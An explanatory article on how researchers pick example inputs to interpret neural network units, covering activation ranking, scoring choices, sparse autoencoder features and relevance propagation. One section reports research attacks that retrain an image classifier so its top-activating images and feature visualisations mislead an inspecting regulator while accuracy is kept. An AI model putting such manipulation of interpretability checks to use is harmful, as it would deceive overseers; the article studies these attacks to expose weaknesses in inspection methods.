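# Choosing example inputs to explain a neural network concept, and finding the part of each example that matters

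## What a reference sample is and what it has to show

A reference sample is a real input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, that researchers show to illustrate what one element in a neural network responds to. If the nine photographs that produce the highest outputs from an element of an image classifier all contain a dog's face, the natural guess is that the element detects dog faces.

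Researchers have to guess an element's concept because the elements come without labels. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, that turns an input into an output, such as pixels into the name of an object or text into a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs are good. Nobody decides that a given element will stand for dogs, and nothing in the finished network records what it stands for. Researchers can feed in inputs and measure the number the element outputs for each. They then have to infer the element's concept, which is the property of the inputs that explains those numbers.

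### Units and activations

An element under study is called a unit, and the number it outputs is its activation. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines an image classifier trained on 1.3 million labelled images to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The classifier's first layer has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. The network slides each filter across the image and computes how strongly the pixels at each position match it. This produces a grid of numbers for each filter, called its activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and zeros where it does not. A filter together with its activation map is called a channel.

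Each later layer does the same to the grids from the layer before it, so its channels can respond to more complicated things. In this network the second layer responds to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs. By the end of the fifth layer each channel's grid has shrunk to 6 by 6, or 36 numbers for a whole photograph. Researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit because it applies the same filter at every position. To compare photographs, they reduce the channel's grid to a single number, such as its largest value.

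A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A unit has an activation at each token, so a text gives a row of activations rather than the grid an image gives. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model whose middle layer has 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to get a web page).

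That neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Image models have such neurons too. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images synthesised to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Reference samples for a polysemantic neuron can mislead, since a handful of examples may happen to illustrate only one of its meanings.

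Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get cleaner units. An SAE is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of 512 neuron activations at one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed pattern across the 512 neurons, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly pattern $i$ is present. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 patterns, eight times the number of neurons, and training penalises large strengths so that most are zero at any given token. Each pattern is an SAE feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation. Features, like neurons, come without labels.

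One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Someone looking only at neurons would have missed it, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature because a program can easily recognise Arabic characters, so it is probably tidier than most. Even so, 98% of the tokens are Arabic script above an activation of 5, but only 25% are at the faintest activations, so someone who saw only the strongest examples would think the feature cleaner than it is.

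### A detector of red spots

Suppose a channel in an image classifier responds to red spots, but the researcher studying it does not know this. She runs 50,000 photographs through the network and records the largest value in the channel's activation map for each. The nine photographs with the highest values show six woodpeckers on tree trunks, two ladybirds and a car with its brake lights on.

Looking at the full photographs, she might well write "woodpecker" and dismiss the other three as noise. So she crops each photograph to the part where the activation map is high. Each of the nine crops shows a red blob, and she writes "red spot" instead.

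The name is a testable hypothesis. If it is right, a red button on a white shirt should excite the channel, but a blue button or a wall painted red should not. If the red wall excites the channel, "red" is a better name. If the blue button does, the concept may be any small, vivid patch.

Each step can go wrong without noticeably affecting the others. If the channel also responded to yellow beaks, only a little less strongly, the top nine images might not include one. Cutting out part of an image can't separate redness from roundness, because both occupy the same pixels. Trying a name only on more woodpeckers is a weak test of it.

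*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a real channel much like the invented one, channel 10 in a layer of an image classifier. Its reference samples, masked to hide the irrelevant parts, were all red. The paper names the concept "red spot" and acknowledges that the name reflects a subjective reading of the examples. In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the channel contributes most at the bird's head, which has a red mark, but it also contributes at the tail, where the red forms a stripe, so perhaps "red" deserves more confidence than "spot".

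*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) represents a neuron by the set of all image patches on which its activation exceeds a fixed threshold. That set is usually far too large to look at, so reference samples are a small selection from it, and a description based on them compresses it further. Both steps lose information. For example, the paper's automated system, MILAN, left cupcakes out of its description of a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

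### Real and synthesised examples

A reference sample comes out of an existing dataset. The alternative is to manufacture an input for the unit. One starts from an image of random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(\mathbf{x}_t)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}$$

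where $a(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation for image $\mathbf{x}$ and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, use the name activation maximization for this kind of synthesis. Achtibat and colleagues use it for picking out the real inputs with the highest activation as well, and the wider usage is convenient.

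Without further constraints, the synthesis produces meaningless images. Nguyen and colleagues show one that strongly excites a classifier's "bell pepper" unit but that no person would recognise as a pepper or anything else. Researchers therefore add a constraint, such as a penalty on rough textures or a second network that can only generate natural-looking images. This improves the results a great deal, but it can then be hard to tell whether a detail in the image comes from the unit or from the constraint.

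Everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the activation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the photograph alone isn't enough to tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. When they synthesised images to make a captioning system output "A bird is sitting on a branch", the images showed branches but no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the system's caption still mentioned a bird. This would have been hard to discover from an ordinary collection of bird photographs, where most branches have birds on them.

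Real examples show the range of inputs that excite a unit better than synthesised ones do. Synthesis tends to produce one extreme case, whereas a dataset contains inputs that excite the unit strongly, moderately and barely, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) notes. In one of the article's examples, a unit's synthesised image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. A more varied batch of synthesised images included some without eyes, so fur became the likelier concept. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this. They also included an input people would be unlikely to think of testing, a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to excite the unit. Olah and colleagues likewise use synthesised images to establish what causes a unit to fire, and dataset examples to see how it behaves in practice and whether it responds to a second kind of thing.

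Most current practice uses real examples, especially for language models, where an input is a string of separate tokens and a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. But a real input also contains things unrelated to the concept, as when a photo of a bird also shows a branch. Much of the work of preparing reference samples goes into dealing with this extra content.

### Three questions that one picture can blur

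A photograph used to explain the red-spot channel might show a woodpecker with its head highlighted in bright colours. A viewer could take this to mean that red spots excite the channel, that the classifier relies on the channel when it answers "woodpecker", or that the evidence for that answer lies at the bird's head. These are separate claims, and the picture supports only the one its maker computed.

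A unit's activations show which inputs excite it, but not what the network uses it for. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the top examples would look identical in both cases.

To find out what the model uses a unit for, we have to look at how the unit contributes to the output. A common tool for this is attribution, which divides an output among the things that contributed to it. For example, if the classifier gives "woodpecker" a score of 10, an attribution method might assign 5 points to a channel for dotted feathers, 4 to the red-spot channel, 3 to a channel for beaks and −2 to a channel for water, for a total of 10. A unit's share is its relevance. The method can also divide the score among the pixels,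 and the result, drawn over the image, is a heatmap. Attribution methods do not always agree on how to divide the score. Achtibat and colleagues build on one called relevance propagation.

Their best evidence that a channel's activation can differ from its use in a prediction comes from four channels that all respond to buttons. The four activation maps for a given photograph are partly similar, but the channels are not redundant, because their relevance depends on the class. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons count in favour of the class, the channel for keyboard-style buttons counts against it, and the fourth is active but gets no relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs are almost reversed. The fourth channel matters for typewriter keyboards.

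Zeiler and Fergus had found a similar gap by a cruder method. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and watched how the network's responses changed. The most active channel in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's confidence in the correct answer was most sensitive to the wheel, so explaining that answer by the most active channel would have pointed to the wrong part of the car.

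Even with the right examples, a viewer may not see which part of each one matters. The nine image patches that most strongly activated one channel in the same network seemed to have little in common, because the objects in the foreground were all different. When Zeiler and Fergus traced the activations back to the pixels, they found that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

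Work on language models makes much the same distinction between what activates a feature and what the model uses it for. *From Input to Output* (2026) sorts automated methods into those that interpret an SAE feature from the texts that activate it and those that interpret it from its effects on the output. It proposes describing a feature as a link between those texts and those effects. This seems right, but a grid of examples is not enough to explain that link.

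### Where the practice came from and where it is now

The idea predates artificial networks of any significant size. Neuroscientists call the inputs that make a nerve cell fire most strongly its preferred stimuli. In the classic case, from 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from cells in a cat's visual cortex and had got no response by showing the animal spots of light. The history *The life of the cortical column* recounts that they had been on one cell for hours when they slid in a slide with a black dot, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell responded to lines at a particular angle, and it had fired at a faint line of shadow cast by the moving slide rather than at the dot. Hubel and Wiesel had not realized that their stimulus contained this line.

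Zeiler and Fergus brought the approach to image classifiers. For each channel, they showed the nine strongest activations, rather than only the strongest, alongside the corresponding image patches. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues described showing the top nine images as common practice, but warned that all nine may reflect just one of the several things a unit responds to.

Today the examples mostly appear in online displays of SAE features, and there are far too many features for people to name by hand. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version, and a demonstration on the public site Neuronpedia, though the team has also made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. A typical Neuronpedia page shows a feature in a Llama model that is active on 0.004% of tokens. The language model GPT-4o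 mini labeled it "various forms of the Arabic script". But the words whose probability the feature raises most are variants of "Title", and no Arabic appears near the top of the list. The listed effects are small, so this may mean little, but the label clearly doesn't help predict them.

Language models took over the naming on a large scale when OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. By GPT-4's own scoring, just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got a description that accounted for most of their strongest behaviour. The explaining models have since become much more capable, and the examples they receive have changed. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Gemini model receives short snippets from documents at several levels of activation, including some on which the feature is inactive,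 and writes a description of at most 20 words. Models sometimes replace the human viewer as well. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives GPT-5.6-Terra a feature's top images, with the active patches highlighted, and asks which of two new images will activate the feature more.

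## Ranking inputs by activation

Ranking a dataset by activation is the simplest way to find reference samples, and still a common one. The researcher runs every input through the network, reduces each activation map to a single score, and keeps the *k* inputs with the highest scores. One pass through the dataset is enough for all the units, because the network computes all their activations for each input and a program only has to keep a running list of the *k* highest-scoring inputs for each unit.

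### Turning a map into a score

Achtibat and colleagues describe two ways to reduce a channel's map to one number, which they call maximization targets. If $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation at position $i$ of the map for image $\mathbf{x}$, the sum and maximum targets are

$$T_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x}) \qquad\qquad T_{\max}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i z_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Take three images whose maps are only 3 by 3:

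$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&9&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\-1&9&-1\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Score | A | B | C | Top image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 9 | 1 | A |
| Maximum | 2 | 9 | 9 | B and C tie |
| Sum after a ReLU | 18 | 9 | 9 | A |
| Sum of squares | 36 | 81 | 89 | C |

A ranks first by sum, although nothing in it activates the channel strongly. Ranking by maximum puts A last but leaves B and C tied, so an irrelevant detail such as file order decides which of them appears higher.

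C contains the same strong response as B, but its eight values of −1 nearly cancel it in the sum. Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after each filter, so C's sum depends on whether the researcher records the map before or after the ReLU. If the map is recorded after, C's sum rises from 1 to 9, equal to B's, and A's is still the highest at 18. C's maximum stays the same, because a ReLU changes the largest value only when every value in the map is negative.

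Other formulas can rank the inputs differently. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) scores a channel by the sum of its squared activations. Squaring favours strong responses over widespread ones, so A ranks last, but it also turns −1 into +1. If the map still contains negative numbers, C ranks above B because the values that lowered its plain sum now raise its score.

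The mean is the sum divided by the number of positions, so it ranks images in the same order as the sum if all the maps are the same size. The choice between them matters for texts, which vary in length. A sum over tokens favours long passages, and a mean favours short ones in which a single strong token makes up a large share of the total. The maximum depends less on length, though a longer passage has more chances to contain a strong token.

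### Textures and small objects

On a 6 by 6 map, a brick wall that produces an activation of 1 at all 36 positions has a higher sum than a ladybird that produces 20 at one position and zero elsewhere. Ranking by sum suits a channel that detects brickwork, because a texture covers an area and a whole wall shows it better than one vivid brick. For the red-spot channel, ranking by maximum is better because it puts the ladybird first.

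Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tested this reasoning on units whose concepts they knew in advance. They modified a layer of an image classifier and trained it so that one unit responded to pictures of airplanes, another to beds and another to people. The training requires one score per picture, and they tried four: the mean of the unit's activation map, its maximum, the mean of its positive values only, and a compromise called max-pool-mean, which divides the map into small regions and averages the largest value from each.

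They then measured how well each score separated pictures of the concept from other pictures, using AUC, the probability that a random picture of the concept scores higher than a random picture without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They did this at the 2nd layer, which can represent little more than colour and texture, and at the 16th, which can represent objects.

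| Score | Airplane, layer 2 | Bed, layer 2 | Person, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.687 | 0.714 | 0.981 | 0.853 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.589 | 0.759 | 0.992 | 0.904 | 0.969 |
| Positive mean | 0.798 | 0.614 | 0.757 | 0.992 | 0.924 | 0.968 |
| Max-pool-mean | 0.818 | 0.692 | 0.757 | 0.993 | 0.906 | 0.966 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the mean, and so the sum, suits lower-level concepts and the maximum suits higher-level ones. The results at layer 16 support this for all three concepts. At layer 2 the mean is clearly better for airplanes and beds, but the maximum is better for people. Max-pool-mean is within 0.02 of the best score in every column.

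The compromise adapts to the layer because activation maps shrink as the network gets deeper. With 3 by 3 regions, a 6 by 6 map leaves only four numbers to average, so one strong response has a weight of one quarter in the score. A 60 by 60 map leaves 400 numbers, so the same response has little effect on the score.

This is modest evidence for a general rule. It covers three concepts in one network, and the score was part of the training, so each row of the table describes a differently trained network. Explaining an ordinary network is a slightly different problem, because the unit is fixed and the goal is to find the score that best reveals its concept.

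The experiment does show how much the choice of score can affect what a person sees. The top ten images for the layer-2 "bed" unit shared warm colours when ranked by the mean, while those ranked by the maximum seemed to share boundaries between colours. For the "person" unit, the top images showed dense textures under the mean and dark backgrounds with vertical lights under max-pool-mean.

Achtibat and colleagues agree that images chosen by maximum activation can be harder to read, because the concept may occupy only a small part of the image. They think it is better to crop the image or add a heatmap than to stop ranking by the maximum. That seems right for small objects, where ranking by the sum can select the wrong images, which cropping can't fix.

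### Choices that often go unstated

The caption "top activating images" leaves out several decisions, including the number of images to show, *k*. Zeiler and Fergus showed nine per channel, and Chen and colleagues showed ten. How extreme the top *k* images are depends on the size of the dataset. The top ten of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images are the most extreme 0.0008%, while the top ten of 1,000 images are the top 1%. Using the same *k* on a larger dataset therefore gives more extreme examples, and perhaps a narrower range of them.

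The dataset also limits what the ranking can find. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may lack many images that would be informative about a unit. If the researcher studying the red-spot channel had used a dataset of birds, she would have found no ladybirds or brake lights, and "woodpecker" would have seemed a more accurate name for the channel than it was.

Another decision is whether to rank whole images or parts of them. This comes up especially with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and compute activations for each patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a study in which people annotated 6,600 SAE features from three such networks. The annotators found features much easier to interpret when they saw the patches with the highest activations as well as the top images, which are commonly shown alone.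 Features in the early layers looked meaningless from whole images but were consistent at the level of patches.

One of these features responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits entirely within one patch. A reader would struggle to work this out from a page of full photographs, because most of them contain dozens of corners.

Averaging a feature's activation over an image's patches would hide a strong activation on a single patch. If an image has 256 patches, an activation of 10 on one patch and zero on the rest gives an average of about 0.04, which is lower than the average from a faint activation of 0.05 on every patch. The mean is the sum target divided by the number of patches, so it also favors activations that cover the whole image.

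One problem with ranking patches is that a single image can fill several places in the list. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a classifier of aircraft photographs. The classifier's last stage divides each of the roughly 1,000 test photographs into 49 patches, for a total of about 49,000. For each feature, Sharma ranked all the patches and kept the top 50, with no stated limit on how many could come from the same photograph.

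Some of the resulting lists are very uniform. One feature's top 50 patches all show Boeing 737s, another's all show Boeing 747s and a third's all show the Dash 8, a turboprop airliner. Each feature appears to be specific to one type of aircraft, but its list may provide closer to a dozen pieces of evidence for this than 50. The photographs fall into 70 classes, with an average of only about 14 per class in the test set, so 50 patches from a class of that size must include several from the same photographs. Readers need the number of distinct photographs to judge how much evidence a list provides.

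The simplest remedy is to list only the best patch from each image. This gives the same list as ranking whole images by the maximum target and then showing the patch where the maximum occurs.

Near-duplicate inputs cause the same problem. A dataset may contain several frames of the same scene, or a legal notice copied onto thousands of web pages, and a unit will respond almost identically to each copy. Nine copies of a licence agreement provide little more information about a text feature than one does. A program can skip any input that is too similar to one already on the list, but someone has to choose the similarity threshold. A strict threshold may exclude slightly different examples that would have shown what the unit ignores.

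Researchers often select among units as well as inputs. Sharma ranked the 8,192 features of his SAE by each feature's average activation over its top 50 patches, looked at the first 100, and chose eight for further experiments because they were interpretable and varied. This is a sensible way to find good cases to study, but we can't judge from those eight how interpretable a typical feature is.

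### Extreme examples and typical ones

Even a carefully made list contains only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which may not resemble the rest. Achtibat and colleagues give adversarial examples as the clearest case. These are images with small, deliberate changes that people barely notice but that cause a network to give a wrong answer. They can produce very high activations without representing the unit's normal behavior.

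Ordinary datasets contain few deliberate attacks, but the top images can still leave out a lot about a feature. In the two-image test from *From Activation to Intervention*, the images in each pair were similar overall but differed sharply in their activations. With only the top images to go on, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 61% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset and the network, where guessing would give 50%.

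Researchers can sample weaker activations as well as strong ones, or rank inputs by relevance instead of activation. The basic method does neither, and relies on the top-ranked inputs being representative of the rest.

### Changing the top images on purpose

Nanfack and colleagues ask how far that assumption can fail. They imagine a company that must let a regulator inspect its model but wants the regulator to misunderstand it. Before the inspection, the company trains the model a little further to change which images rank highest by activation, without changing the model's answers.

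The extra training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \alpha\, L_{\text{attack}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{maintain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The second penalty grows when the network's outputs move away from the original network's outputs. For the attack they call push-down, the first penalty is

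$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta) = \sum_{j} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in \text{top}_j} \sum_i z_{j,i}(\mathbf{x})^2$$

where $\text{top}_j$ is the set of ten images that originally excited channel $j$ the most, and $z_{j,i}$ is the channel's activation at position $i$. Minimising it drives the channel's response to those images towards zero, so other images take their places.

They ran the attack on AlexNet, an image classifier with about 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Attacking one channel replaced its top images and lowered accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. This isn't very impressive, because the network barely depends on any single channel. Switching that one off altogether lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Attacking every channel in a layer at once is harder, because the layer must still pass on the information used to classify images. In the fifth layer, the attack still replaced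 nearly all the top images in the channels they display, and accuracy fell to 56.2%. The same attack worked on a more accurate classifier, EfficientNet. It had much less effect on AlexNet's early layers, where the new top images tended to show the same colours and textures as the old ones.

A second attack, push-up, moves images of the attacker's choice up the ranking. Nanfack and colleagues trained the network so that 100 photographs of goldfish would activate as many channels as possible more strongly than the other images did. For many channels, some or all of the top ten images were then goldfish. The network's accuracy after the attack was 56.3%.

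They compared how each channel ranked a large set of images before and after the attack, to see what had changed below the top ten. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the order is unchanged and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average in the fifth layer was 0.53 after push-down and 0.65 after push-up, so roughly 77% and 83% of image pairs kept their order. A channel's top images could therefore all be goldfish even though it ranked most other images much as before. The goldfish were its strongest inputs, but they were a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

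Nanfack and colleagues also considered whether the attack had simply moved each concept to a different channel, where an inspector could still find it. They found little sign of this, but they warn that their measures for detecting it may be imperfect.

The attack closest to the regulator's situation concerns gender. The researchers took 200 neurons near AlexNet's output that seemed to respond to people, and trained the network so that these neurons responded similarly to men and women. For one neuron, the 30 images that activated it most became almost twice as balanced by gender. But the gender gap in how often the model recognised baseball players hardly changed, falling from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points. An inspector judging the model by the top images would have overestimated how much its gender bias had fallen.

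Synthesised images offered a possible check, because a careful inspector would notice if they disagreed with a channel's top photographs. After push-up, the images that Nanfack and colleagues generated to activate each channel had barely changed. One still suggested cats, although most of that channel's top photographs now showed goldfish.

A later attack removes this check. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, chose two target photographs and raised the activations for every image in a small neighbourhood around each. Synthesis changes an image in small steps that increase the activation, so these steps can lead it into a raised region. Most channels in the attacked layer ended up with the same top photographs and nearly the same synthesised image. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.0% when they attacked the fifth layer and 55.7% when they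 attacked the fourth.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) notes that the attack preserves the network's performance without explicitly preserving its internal workings. This is a fair objection to the result, because the attack may have changed what the channels do as well as how they look. The rankings suggest that this varied by layer. In the fifth layer, τ averaged 0.75, so the channels kept most of their old behaviour even though their examples were misleading. In the fourth it was −0.28, so most pairs of images had swapped places. Those channels had new functions, and an inspector would have been right to describe them differently after the attack.

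## Ranking inputs by how much the model uses the unit

The goldfish attack on AlexNet was possible because a photograph can strongly activate a channel without much affecting the network's answer. This also happens in networks that nobody has tampered with. Achtibat and colleagues therefore propose complementing activation ranking with relevance maximization, which ranks images by a channel's relevance to an answer.

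### Dividing a score layer by layer

Their attribution method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts from the score for one class and works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it.

During the ordinary forward pass, unit $j$ adds up contributions from the units in the layer below. Each contribution is the lower unit's activation $a_i$ times a weight $w_{ij}$ learned in training:

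$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij} \qquad\qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

LRP gives lower unit $i$ a fraction of $j$'s relevance equal to its fraction of $j$'s total. A lower unit usually feeds many units above it, so it collects relevance from all of them:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

In the earlier example, the red-spot channel received 4 of the 10 points for "woodpecker". Suppose its activation was 2, of which 1.5 came from a channel for redness and 0.5 from a channel for round outlines. The redness channel then gets 1.5/2 of the 4 points, which is 3, and the outline channel gets 1. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

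The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1, so each layer has the same total relevance as the layer above:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$$

This property is called conservation. The 10 points for "woodpecker" still add up to 10 when they reach the pixels, with some pixels counting against the answer. Conservation lets us say that a channel accounts for 40% of a score. In practice, a little relevance is lost. Some goes to the bias, a constant that many units add to their sum. Some is lost because implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero.

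### Following one channel

By the time relevance reaches the pixels, LRP has mixed together what came through every channel. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues built on LRP, keeps the channels apart by blocking the ones the researcher has not chosen:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In layers where the researcher makes no choice, $m_j$ is 1 for every unit. To follow the red-spot channel, she keeps its 4 points, sets the points for feathers, beaks and water to zero, and continues down through the layers. The points that reach the pixels add up to 4 and show which parts of the image contributed to "woodpecker" through that channel.

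She can also choose units in more than one layer. Choosing "woodpecker" at the output and the red-spot channel lower down keeps only the relevance that passed through both. Choosing two channels in the same layer adds their relevance together.

This separation can change which features seem to matter most. In one photograph of a dog, an ordinary heatmap was brightest around the eye, but a channel for fur had contributed more to the answer than a channel for eyes. The eye was brighter because the eye channel's smaller total contribution was spread over far fewer pixels.

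Relevance maximization needs only the channel's relevance at each position of its map, which LRP computes anyway on its way down to the pixels. The two targets match the ones for activation:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x}\,|\,\theta) \qquad\qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\max}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i R_i(\mathbf{x}\,|\,\theta)$$

Here $i$ runs over the positions of the map, and $\theta$ is the set of choices, including the class whose score LRP divides. The program needs both a forward and a backward pass for each image, but this is practical. Achtibat and colleagues processed 50,000 images for all 13 convolutional layers of a classifier in 21 minutes on one graphics card.

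### A strong response that comes to nothing

Achtibat and colleagues use a small piece of a network to show how activation and relevance can come apart. One unit takes two features as inputs, adds the first, subtracts the second and applies a ReLU. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, its output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose the first feature is red spots and the second is shiny metal. A photograph of a car's brake lights gives (5, 6), and one of a woodpecker gives (3, 1).

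| Photograph | Features | Output | Relevance of red spots | Relevance of metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lights | (5, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woodpecker | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | −1 |

For the woodpecker, the relevance to divide is the output, 2. Red spots contributed 3 to that total, so their relevance is 3/2 × 2 = 3, and metal's is −1/2 × 2 = −1. For the brake lights, the sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so there is no relevance to divide. Ranking by relevance therefore puts the woodpecker first, although the brake lights have the higher activation, 5 compared with 3.

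A feature can affect the output and still have zero relevance. Removing the metal from the brake-light photograph would raise the output from 0 to 5, because the metal feature was keeping the unit switched off. LRP still gives that feature zero relevance. A ranking by relevance can therefore miss images in which a unit's main effect is to suppress something.

In a real network, a channel feeds many units in the next layer, so a strong activation usually affects at least one of them. Achtibat and colleagues measured the correlation between activation and relevance in a middle layer of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Across the positions of one channel's map, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.111. For one strongly active neuron, meaning one position in a map, the correlation across images was 0.547.

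The higher correlation is more useful for deciding which images to show, because it compares images rather than positions. It suggests that relevance partly follows activation, as expected from a rule that multiplies by $a_i$. But it comes from a single neuron, and a correlation over many images is weak evidence of whether the top eight would be the same.

### What the two rankings show

The paper's direct comparisons are more informative because they show what a reader would have concluded. One concerns channel 350 in a late layer of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Of the ten classes that activated it most on average, eight were vehicles such as ambulances and fire trucks, and two were bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance were alligators, limousines and crocodiles.

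The channel seems to respond to vehicles and to coarse patterns, and the classifier uses its response to patterns mainly for reptile scales. The brightly coloured vehicles and vegetables in the activation list would give a reader little reason to think of crocodiles. In the alligator photograph at the top of the relevance list, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance photograph at the top of the activation list, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

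We can check a second comparison against the weights. The top images by activation were green for both channel 38 and channel 55 in the first layer of a bird classifier, but the top images by relevance for channel 55 were yellow. First-layer weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so they are easy to read. Both channels add green, but channel 38 subtracts red while channel 55 subtracts blue. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so it activates channel 55 almost as much as green does and hardly activates channel 38.

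Green still activates channel 55 most, so the activation ranking was correct. But it did not show the difference between the two channels, which is that one of them also detects yellow feathers.

Using relevance also makes the choice between the sum and the maximum less important. For one VGG-16 channel, three of the four rankings produced underwater and seaside pictures, but ranking by maximum activation produced mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. For another channel, three rankings produced bow ties and neckties, but ranking by summed activation produced round orange things. Across the network's layers, the lists chosen by summed and maximum relevance overlapped more than the lists chosen by summed and maximum activation.

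However, two versions of a score can agree and still be wrong. Achtibat and colleagues decided that the list of dog legs was the misleading one by looking at which classes the channel was most relevant for, such as coral reefs and scuba divers. This uses relevance to choose between relevance and activation, even though the dog legs did activate the channel.

They also compared activation lists with relevance lists. Even with the sum target, which produced the most similar lists, the two kinds shared less than 30% of their images on average. Part of this difference is harmless, because almost every photograph contains something that would activate an early channel for red stripes, so two lists can contain entirely different photographs and still illustrate the same concept.

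A better test of relevance is to switch channels off and see how the network's output changes. Achtibat and colleagues did this for 250 images that VGG-16 classified with more than 50% confidence. For each image, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by relevance and set them to zero one at a time, most relevant first. Removing 14 channels cut the network's confidence by 85%, and removing 20 cut it by 95%. When they removed the least relevant channels first, confidence stayed above 15% of its original value until only about four channels were left.

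This is good evidence that relevance identifies the channels that contribute to a given answer, but weaker evidence for relevance maximization, which compares one channel across many images rather than many channels within one image. A score could rank channels well but images poorly if, for example, it were inflated for every channel on some images.

### The watermark filters

In the paper's most useful case, VGG-16 correctly classified a photograph of a safe, but the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues looked up the channels with the most relevance in that band.

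The images that activated these channels most strongly showed thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs, and nothing in them suggested watermarks. When images were ranked by relevance instead, the top ones mostly showed written characters. The channels respond to white strokes in general, but the classifier uses these channels mostly for lettering.

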